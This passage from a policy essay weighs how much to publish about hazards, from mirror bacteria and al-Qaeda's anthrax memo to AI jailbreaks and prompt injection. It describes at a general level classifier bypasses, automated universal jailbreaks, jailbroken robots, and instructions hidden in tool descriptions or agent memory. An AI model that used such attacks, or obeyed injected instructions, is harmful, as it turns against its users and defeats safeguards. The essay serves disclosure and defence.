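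Lewis and colleagues also compare the worst that could happen in each case. They think the new toxin might have been used for terrorism but probably wouldn't have caused a global catastrophe, because even state weapons programmes struggled to distribute toxins widely. They are more worried about a 2001 experiment in which Australian researchers, looking for a way to control mice, altered a mouse virus and found that it killed vaccinated animals. Somebody might try the same thing with smallpox, a related virus that infects humans. Since that could threaten civilisation, they would require a much stronger reason to publish.

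Lewis and colleagues usually recommend caution when the danger is uncertain, because they think underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. This is sensible for a contagious virus, but the toxin case shows that caution can also do harm. They partly allow for this by placing a high value on information that clarifies how great a danger is. In the toxin case, that would have meant getting samples to several qualified laboratories quickly, whatever the journal decided to print.

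Their other main proposal is to make these decisions before the research begins. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, sets out a procedure for this. When researchers propose a project, they assess the information it might produce, and they repeat the assessment early in the work and at the end. Most projects pass quickly, but the few that raise serious concerns go to an independent reviewer, who can recommend withholding methods or data. In rare cases the organisation would stop the project.

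### The warning about mirror life

Scientists can warn about some biological dangers before anybody has created them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life relies mostly on one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. Some scientists fear that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it could spread without the natural checks that limit ordinary bacteria.

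In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science* and released a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. They acknowledged that publication would draw attention to something potentially destructive. They didn't think publicity was always the best response to a threat, but they thought it was necessary in this case for two reasons.

Their first reason was that well-meaning researchers would otherwise probably create mirror bacteria. Many academics had regarded mirror life as a worthwhile long-term goal, and several funders had supported work towards it. A private warning could have reached the leading laboratories, but not every student, company and grant committee that might later contribute. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on the *Science* article, makes the same point by calling the threat distant and avoidable, "but only if we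 have common knowledge of it".

The second reason concerned people who might want to misuse the technology. The scientists estimated that creating a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people, a large budget and unrestricted access to specialised supplies. A reckless group couldn't do this alone, but it could benefit if mainstream scientists did most of the work first. If the warning persuaded those scientists to stop, the group would lose their help and learn very little from the warning that it could use soon. The scientists also thought they could keep the barriers high by avoiding a few critical steps, provided discussion began while those barriers were still in place.

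The remedy here is for nobody to build what the publication warns about, which works only if the warning comes early. This also helps explain why the publication included so much detail. A short warning would have given an attacker the same basic idea, but it would have given sceptical biologists little reason to abandon a research goal, because they needed enough detail to check the argument.

One objection is that the second reason covers only the near future. The report will still be available when the technology is cheaper, and a patient government could begin work based on it. Other critics think the danger is too speculative and remote to justify restrictions, and worry that alarm will hold back useful research on mirror-image molecules, some of which may make good medicines. The scientists had already said that their measures could leave the vast majority of beneficial research unrestricted,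 though they accepted that deciding where to draw the boundaries would need wide discussion.

The warning reached the people it was meant for. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, written by supporters of restraint, reports that researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. This is better evidence of an effect on defenders than anyone has produced for the milk paper. But the article warns that voluntary restraint isn't enough. It argues that if the technology became feasible, it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated attacker, so it calls on governments to turn the scientists' concerns into lasting policy. Whether publishing was the right decision therefore depends partly on laws that governments have not yet passed.

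### What al-Qaeda's memo can prove

The mirror-life scientists knowingly accepted an attention hazard. The usual evidence that such hazards are real in biology is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, sent to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading about biological and chemical weapons, called them extremely dangerous but wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". In his account, the enemy had done this by warning again and again that they were easy to make.

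If the message is accurate, a very general warning was enough to do harm. Al-Zawahiri was referring to public statements that such weapons were dangerous and easy to make, not to a laboratory method. Those statements would count as a named harm on the five-level scale used for the warehouse robot.

However, there are good reasons not to take the sentence literally. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* reports that the organisation al-Qaeda set up in the early 1990s already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and that in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated the group's interest to 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Another possible trigger was a 1997 television appearance in which the US defence secretary held up a bag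 of sugar to show how little anthrax could kill half of Washington. These explanations are compatible, since the Tokyo attack could have interested the group in such weapons generally and American officials could have turned its attention to germs.

Al-Zawahiri was also writing to a colleague with whom he was about to start a weapons programme. Telling him that the enemy feared these weapons was a good way to win support for the programme, even if al-Zawahiri had first heard of them some other way. A journalist found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul, which the seller said had come from Atif's office. We have no comparable record of groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing. From this one document, we can tell that a warning may attract an attacker, but not how often this happens or whether the group would have become interested anyway.

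The warning did not lead to a successful attack, because the programme failed. Its initial budget was between $2,000 and $4,000. The first scientist al-Qaeda recruited could not obtain the material he needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Al-Zawahiri had read scientific articles and books, but he told Atif that the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward was to find a specialist.

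Later accounts have sometimes made the case look stronger than it is. According to the RAND framework, al-Qaeda replicated methods from scientific journals and, guided entirely by open literature, set up a laboratory and began to grow anthrax. But in the message quoted by the Combating Terrorism Center, al-Zawahiri only listed the journals and suggested that Atif find someone to obtain the articles. The centre's account focuses on the group's difficulty in finding expertise and materials. The memo doesn't justify removing technical detail from a publication.

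The memo is better evidence against exaggerating how easy an attack is. The claim that the weapons were easy to make attracted al-Zawahiri, but al-Qaeda's experience suggests that they were not easy for a group like his. An author who tells readers that "anyone could do this" may encourage an attacker without helping defenders. A plain account of how hard the attack is would often be more accurate and less inviting.

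Lewis and colleagues give an older example of a warning that backfired. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocol, Japan inferred that they considered the weapons useful and then developed its own. Few people would conclude that the protocol was a mistake. An author can still publish a warning that will interest some attackers if it also leads enough people to protect themselves.

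### US policy since the 2024 rules

The US government has mostly regulated which biological research it pays for, not how much detail scientists publish. A 1985 presidential directive said that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. In March 2012, at the height of the H5N1 dispute, the government introduced a policy to oversee dual-use research. In 2024 it combined that policy with its rules for experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

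The combined policy did not take effect on 6 May 2025 as planned, although institutions that receive federal money had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

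The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and for certain research abroad. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the policy judges research by its potential consequences, whereas the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. This answers a long-standing criticism that dangerous work could escape review if it used an organism that wasn't on the list. Researchers, institutions and funders must each attest that a project falls outside the banned categories before it goes ahead, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous work.

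According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, the policy is meant to safeguard knowledge related to high-risk experiments, but not to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied work. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless the research involves "an entity of concern", according to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A government group will monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

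An analysis like Wein and Liu's would probably fall outside the new ban, because it used a mathematical model and involved no experiment on a living agent. The journal and the health department would have to settle the same disagreement today much as they did in 2005. A written AI risk framework would probably also fall outside the ban, even if it discussed biological threats.

### Which premises carry over to AI frameworks

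Publication is irreversible in both biology and AI, and Lewis and colleagues' advice to identify the hardest part of an attack applies equally to both, but the hardest part usually differs. In biology it is often laboratory skill and access to materials, which no text can fully supply. Al-Qaeda had the journals but not the specialist, and that lack of skill protected the public. An attack on an AI agent may require only a computer and an account, so a framework's author has less reason than a biologist to assume that a reader who understands the method will fail to carry it out.

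AI weaknesses lack a remedy less often than biological dangers do. A manufacturer can stop a warehouse robot from obeying signs, and an agent's owner can remove its permission to send payments. If a weakness can't be fully repaired, the owner can usually still switch the system off, which nobody can do with an epidemic. Withholding information until somebody develops a cure is defensible for some pathogens, but applying that rule to an AI risk framework would deprive owners of precautions they could take immediately.

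Harm can spread between machines, as when researchers in Shanghai passed an attack from one robot to others nearby. But the machines must have the same weakness and be connected, and a network's owner can cut the connection. The extreme caution that Lewis and colleagues recommend for a possible pandemic would be excessive for most attacks on robots, but more appropriate for an attack that could reach every copy of a widely used agent at once or disable a hospital or power grid.

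The mirror-life scientists' argument for warning early applies well to AI. Companies are still deciding how much authority to give robots and agents, and changing a design is far cheaper than changing a fleet already in use. If a framework persuades them not to build a dangerous feature, they won't have to patch it later. This is a reason to publish the general technique and the evidence behind it soon, even if attackers haven't used it.

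Some AI frameworks also cover dangerous biology, because they list ways people could misuse a model to cause an epidemic. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in an open letter calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. The premises from biology apply in full to an entry on that threat, because the harm could spread, a treatment might not exist, and a model could supply some of the expertise that al-Qaeda lacked. The same document might therefore explain how a sign redirects a robot in enough detail for an engineer to prevent it, but describe biological misuse only as a harm and leave the technique to specialists.

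## Jailbreaks and attacks on AI agents, where fixes are partial

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers often report jailbreaks like software flaws, telling the developer first and publishing later. But a developer can rarely fix a jailbreak as completely as a programmer can fix a bug, so researchers who wait for a fix still have to decide how much to publish.

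### Why a jailbreak is unlike a software bug

A programmer can usually remove a software flaw by correcting particular lines of code, but no line of code determines when an AI model refuses. The model learned to refuse from examples during training, and it may not recognise a harmful request that looks unlike them. The developer can train the model on the request it missed or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks conversations and blocks suspicious ones. Either measure can stop a known jailbreak and still miss others that exploit the same weakness.

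Anthropic had to make such a repair in June 2026. On 9 June it released a model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers got past the classifiers and had the model identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

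According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic still thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

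Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. The two write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given only a few examples. Both views fit the Fable 5 case, because a company can fix a reported jailbreak but can't promise that there are no others.

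One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. When software products share a flaw, it's often because they share code, so one patch can fix them all. But each AI developer has to protect its own model, and it can't do so until it hears about the jailbreak.

Releasing a model's weights makes repair even harder, because nobody can recall them. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who may need only an old copy of the model, run without the developer's classifiers. With ordinary software, keeping an old copy of a vulnerable program doesn't help a hacker break into someone else's updated computer.

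### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Unlike a jailbreak, which comes from the user, prompt injection can make an agent act against an honest user. The agent follows instructions that somebody else has hidden in material it reads, as the warehouse robot follows a sign.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes less obvious places to hide such instructions, such as the description of a tool the agent uses. A document can also corrupt the agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. Chu traces all the surveyed attacks that work through an agent's tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent gives outside material the authority that belongs to its user.

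Like the robot with its signs, the agent can't ignore everything it reads. The developer can train it to be more suspicious, but some hidden instructions will probably still get through. The company running the agent can limit the damage by removing permissions, which works even when the agent tries to follow them. Chu warns that a safeguard on one part of an agent can't detect an attack through another part, so the company needs several safeguards.

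Companies are more willing to treat prompt injection than jailbreaks as a security flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. Of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted jailbreak reports. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that "fully mitigating [it] may be completely infeasible".

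Google's first reason is persuasive for a jailbreak that produces offensive text for the person who asked for it, but weak for one that helps the user attack someone else. The second reason explains why Google might not want to promise a fix, but a company can still learn from a report it can only partly act on.

### What researchers withheld and whom they told

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described an automated way to produce jailbreaks. They developed the attacks on models with public weights and found that many also worked on commercial chatbots. They told the companies about the attacks before publishing, then released their method and code, arguing that the technique was straightforward, resembled earlier work and was within reach of any determined team. They expected the companies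 to block the examples in the paper, but doubted that anyone could adequately fix the underlying problem.

Zou and colleagues followed the usual steps of coordinated disclosure, but notifying the companies in advance helped less than it would have for a software flaw. The companies could block the examples they had seen, but anyone with the code could generate new ones.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested jailbreaks on a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog, often with a 100% success rate. They informed the companies concerned before publishing. Unitree made the dog, but the weakness was in the language model that interpreted its commands, not in its firmware. With robots, a researcher may need to tell both the AI developer, which can train the model to refuse more reliably,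 and the robot's manufacturer, which can add an independent check before the robot moves.

Researchers had no agreed rules for disclosing flaws in AI systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that testers disagreed about when to notify companies and whether to release findings, methods or prompts. It warned that some testers might share too much, while others might tell only a few close contacts, so the public would learn of serious problems late.

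Researchers still differ in how much they release. Burbano and colleagues released the materials for their attacks on robots that read signs, while Maple and colleagues withheld the prompts and code behind their benchmark. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It names the general kinds of framing that worked, such as presenting a request as academic, but leaves out the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. Its author didn't notify the companies, on the grounds that these approaches were already well known and the tests had revealed no new technical flaw.

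That supports publishing the categories, but it is a poor reason for not sending the companies the exact prompts. Developers could have added the prompts to their own tests, and sharing them privately would not have helped attackers.

Academic norms can also push researchers to release more. Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has expected authors to share their code and data by default and to justify anything they withhold. Baek and colleagues limited their detailed analysis of attacks on agents to 22 studies that had released at least one item, such as code, prompts or test data. They caution that public material doesn't prove a study is complete or has been reproduced. Still, reviews like this may leave out work by researchers who had good reasons to withhold everything.

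### What bug bounties let testers publish

Some AI companies pay outsiders to find jailbreaks but often restrict what they can say about them. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, here a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer all five questions in a biological safety test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

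Anthropic has different disclosure rules for different dangers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in its bounty program for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons cannot discuss even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. By contrast, anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement. They are not paid, but they can warn other companies, and they can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Similarly, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish ordinary security flaws but asks them to wait for its written confirmation.

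Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open cyber programme to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not to a difference in severity. Severity could still be part of the explanation, because owners can often patch the software flaws that a cyber jailbreak reveals, but there may be no remedy for a biological weapon. That would justify keeping the prompt and the model's answer secret for a long time. It is a much weaker reason to forbid a general description of the jailbreak after the fix, and such a description could alert other developers to a weakness in their own models.

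Other companies have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Companies can avoid part of the problem by testing safeguards before they release them. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes how Anthropic invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly. At that stage, a successful attack doesn't endanger anyone who relies on the classifiers, and the company can delay the launch until it has responded.

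### Legal protection and shared reporting

People who test a model for harmful answers often break the developer's terms of service and can lose their accounts or be sued. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In 2024 they proposed two commitments for companies.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They also proposed a technical safe harbour, under which the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers for access, so that a company couldn't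 simply exclude its critics.

Companies have partly adopted the legal proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though its coverage remained somewhat unclear. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others. But 36% of vendors had no public reporting channel, and most vendors that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them, so a company's safe harbour may not apply to jailbreaks. There is less sign of progress on independent access, since companies still choose who can join their biology bounties.

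Company promises also don't bind governments. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office to exempt AI testing from a law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* noted that the next chance to change the rules was three years away.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) called for standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected. A year later, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and then built a working version of that infrastructure, an open-source tool to connect them (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The survey found little evidence that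 AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI lets a researcher send one form to several developers, security agencies and databases. The researcher chooses the recipients, and the tool doesn't store reports by default, so it doesn't create a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE and others helped develop it, and several of the organisations involved have agreed to connect their systems. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

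### Whether public results make developers improve

The main argument for publishing jailbreaks in full is that attackers can easily rediscover them and that developers improve only when results are public. The first claim is true of some models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, already public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Withholding one more example for either of those two models would protect almost nobody.

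But the result covered only two of the four models, and Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it restored the model. A working example against a well-defended model could save an attacker months of work. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives the top "discoverability" score to a technique that is public or very easy to find. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Since the scale adds this score to three others, publishing a hard-to-find jailbreak can raise its overall severity rating.

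There is also some evidence that developers need outside pressure. Barton-Cooper's private email to xAI got no real response, while Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the government intervened. But the pressure on Anthropic came from officials who had learned of Amazon's report, not from a prompt anyone could copy, and OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing a draft proposal. Developers may need someone to hold them to account, but that doesn't require publishing a working attack.

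Jailbreaks are also unusually easy to reuse. Many are just text, so a reader can copy one without understanding why it works. Variants may still work after the developer blocks the published version. People with little technical background may be looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

Publishing a jailbreak in full is therefore easiest to defend when equally effective ones are already circulating, and hardest when it works on several companies' models but only one company has had time to respond.

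### What a defender without control of the model can use

Many defenders don't control the model they depend on. A shop that runs a customer-service agent on another company's model can't retrain that model, but it can remove some of the agent's permissions, require a person to approve certain actions, add its own filters or switch to another model. The table shows how different kinds of publication would help the shop and an attacker.

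| What the author publishes | What the shop can do with it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Category of attack | Decide which permissions to remove and which actions need approval | An idea, often one already known |
| Success rate | Compare models and decide how far to trust their refusals | A guide to which model to attack |
| Redacted example | See where the attack enters and what the agent does, then write a harmless test | A pattern to reconstruct |
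| Working example | Check its own agent against that exact attack | A ready-made attack and a starting point for variants |

For prompt injection, knowing only the category of attack is often enough to choose a safeguard, such as requiring a person to approve refunds. Categories also help testers plan which attacks to cover. Before its fuller benchmark, MLCommons (2026) introduced a method for testing jailbreaks that uses a taxonomy to make the results easier to defend and reproduce.

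A success rate helps the shop choose a model only if the models are named. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* removed the names, so readers could learn that no system had earned the top grade but not which ones had done best. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, names four leading models and ranks them by how much it would cost to jailbreak them reliably. The ranking gives buyers a reason to prefer the safer models and developers a reason to improve, without publishing any jailbreak prompts. Attackers also learn which model is cheapest to attack, though they could find that out by trying all four.

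The author also needs to explain what a success rate measures. If an attack works in 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A shop whose agent reads thousands of messages therefore shouldn't treat a 1% rate as safe.

A redacted example can show the shop what the numbers don't, for instance that an instruction in one customer's message made an agent reveal another customer's order. The shop could then try a harmless version of that instruction on its own agent, as the warehouse owner could with a sign, and check whether the agent needs access to other customers' orders.

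A working example would let the shop test its agent immediately, but the test could soon become unreliable. If the model's developer has already blocked that exact text, the agent will pass but may still fail against a slightly different version. The example is much more useful to the developer, who can use it to train the model and to check that a new classifier also catches variants. The researcher can send it to the developer privately.

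## Restricted, delayed and redacted versions

A framework's author can write different versions for different readers, just as a researcher might send a working jailbreak to a developer and publish only a description of it. The author can also withhold some details until a set date or show the full text to only a few people. The table lists five such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What somebody checks | What the public sees | How it tends to fail |
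|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay with a deadline | The finder, under a published policy | Whether the maker has a fix | Little or nothing, then the details | The deadline arrives before owners have installed a fix |
| Private sharing | Whoever holds the information | Whether the recipient belongs to the group | At most, that sharing takes place | People outside the group stay exposed |
| Managed access | A committee | Identity, affiliation and purpose | A version without the sensitive parts | The committee refuses a genuine researcher, or an approved one leaks |
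| Cryptographic commitment | The finder | Whether the text published later matches | A string of characters and a date | Defenders can't act on it |
| Redaction | The author, within any legal limits | Sometimes an outsider reads the full text | What remains | The missing part would have changed the reader's mind |

### Delay with a deadline

Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the patch. A maker that is nearly ready can ask for 14 more days. Without an extension, the team publishes the details after 90 days even if there is no patch.

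The deadline keeps makers from stalling, as Unitree appears to have done, and most makers have met it. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws reported since it began offering extensions in February 2015. Makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. These figures don't show how many flaws the makers would have fixed as quickly without a deadline.

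AI is now shortening disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the company will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. It argues that models can help write fixes, and that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026) reports that Google's team will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

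The risk of delaying disclosure depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. In an example with invented numbers, if that chance is 5% each month, the flaw has an 86% chance of staying private for three months, and waiting does little harm. If the monthly chance is 30%, the flaw has only a 34% chance of staying private that long, and a 90-day wait would often leave owners uninformed while an attacker already had the flaw.

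A shorter deadline doesn't make anyone install a patch sooner, though. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, and the company may not know of every patch. Still, a maintainer with a long queue will find a 30-day deadline hard to meet. Anthropic will negotiate longer timetables for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, so the owner of an old industrial controller may see little change.

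The finder can miss the deadline too. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record about three weeks after it went online and found ten flaws that had passed the 90-day limit without publication (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He also complained that Anthropic promised details once a patch was out in one clause of its policy but told readers in another to expect a 45-day wait after the patch. The two clauses are compatible if the early details are only partial, but the policy doesn't explain this. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers 30 more days.

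A finder also has to choose what to reveal during the wait. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) describes Project Zero's decision to publish the maker, product, report date and deadline within a week of reporting a flaw. Anthropic instead publishes the flaw's severity once the maintainer has the report, but hides the project's name until the deadline. Naming the product lets its users prepare, and for something as large as an operating system it barely narrows an attacker's search. For a small program that few people have examined, the name alone could help an attacker find the flaw.

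Delaying publication works best when a text concerns one product, because the author knows whom to tell and can find out when the fix is ready. A framework entry on a general technique may concern hundreds of makers, so its author would have to choose a publication date another way, for example by asking the largest makers how long they need to change their designs.

### Private sharing among companies and government

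In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, received access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said publishing details of the flaws would be irresponsible because more than 99% of those found still had no patch.

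Choosing large software makers was sensible because one fix by Microsoft or Apple protects many people. But according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, the partners worked under confidentiality agreements they had requested, which limited who else could learn of a finding. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing. Anthropic later loosened the agreements.

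The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the Aurora generator test, when a few committee members knew about the danger but couldn't tell the power companies. Private sharing tends to start with the people the holder already knows. It also leaves no public record, so outsiders have to take the holder's word that the right people were told, as they did when Anthropic passed on its indicators for GTG-1002.

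Rival AI developers could also share information privately. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes a process for them to tell each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce those risks. Competitors have a reason to withhold this information, which may be why Longpre and colleagues found so little sharing.

### Reading rooms for chemical plants

Under the US Clean Air Act, about 15,000 chemical plants and other sites had to file plans that included a worst-case accident scenario, stating how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people lived within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency had intended to publish the plans online, but the FBI and others objected that a searchable collection of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets.

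Congress responded in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. It exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests for a year while the government compared the risks and benefits of publication and wrote permanent rules. The rules, issued in 2000, put paper copies in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors who show identification can read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus those for any plants near their home or workplace. They may take notes but may not make photocopies.

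The rules mainly prevent anyone from assembling the whole collection. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read about all of the roughly 15,000 plants. Residents can still learn how a nearby plant might affect their neighbourhood, which is what they most need to know.

An attacker who has already chosen a plant can learn about it the same way, but must show identification. The limit of ten makes it harder for journalists and researchers to find out which companies run the most dangerous plants, and public comparison might have pushed those companies to use safer chemicals. A framework's author faces a similar decision about rankings and collected tables.

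### Managed access to data on redesigned proteins

DNA synthesis companies screen orders for sequences that would produce dangerous proteins. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found in computer-based studies that AI protein-design tools could alter such proteins in ways the screening missed. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers worked confidentially for ten months with screening companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop improvements. They published the work in *Science* in October 2025, after the improvements had been widely adopted.

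The researchers consulted government agencies and outside experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. As a compromise, the researchers described the weakness in the paper and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

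A researcher who wants the data tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality duty. IBBIS has sorted the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, from summaries to working software. The scheme also provides for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme.

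The H5N1 redaction failed partly because nobody had built a tiered-access system before the papers were ready. IBBIS shows that such a system is possible, and Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to endorse tiered access for an information hazard. Microsoft's account gives no figures for requests, refusals or waiting times, so it is hard to tell how well the committee separates genuine researchers from others. A confidentiality agreement also can't recover a leaked file.

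Managed access gives more control over software than over text, because the operator of a tool on a server can watch for misuse and cut a user off, while someone holding a document can only decide whether to share it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers of access based on risk and notes that managed access provides a basis for overseeing how people use the tools.

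### Proving later what an author knew

A cryptographic commitment lets an author withhold a text and prove later that they already had it. The author runs the text through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, and changing even a comma produces a different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or construct a different document that produces it. The author publishes the string now and the document later, and any reader can then run the function on the document to check that it produces the published string.

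Anthropic publishes commitments for the software flaws its models find, and its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that readers see only the commitment string and a date until the maintainer hears about a flaw. After the report goes out, they also see the flaw's status, severity and discovery date. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and normally releases the underlying document, which includes the flaw's location, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it.

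The match proves that Anthropic had the document when the string appeared, but not that the date printed beside it is accurate. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the string. To verify the date, a sceptical reader would need a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

An author could also cheat by committing to many guesses and revealing only the ones that proved correct. Anthropic limits this by never removing a string from the ledger, even after it withdraws a finding. An attacker can uncover a short text by guessing likely sentences and hashing each one until a string matches. An author who wants to hide a one-sentence framework entry should therefore add random characters before hashing it.

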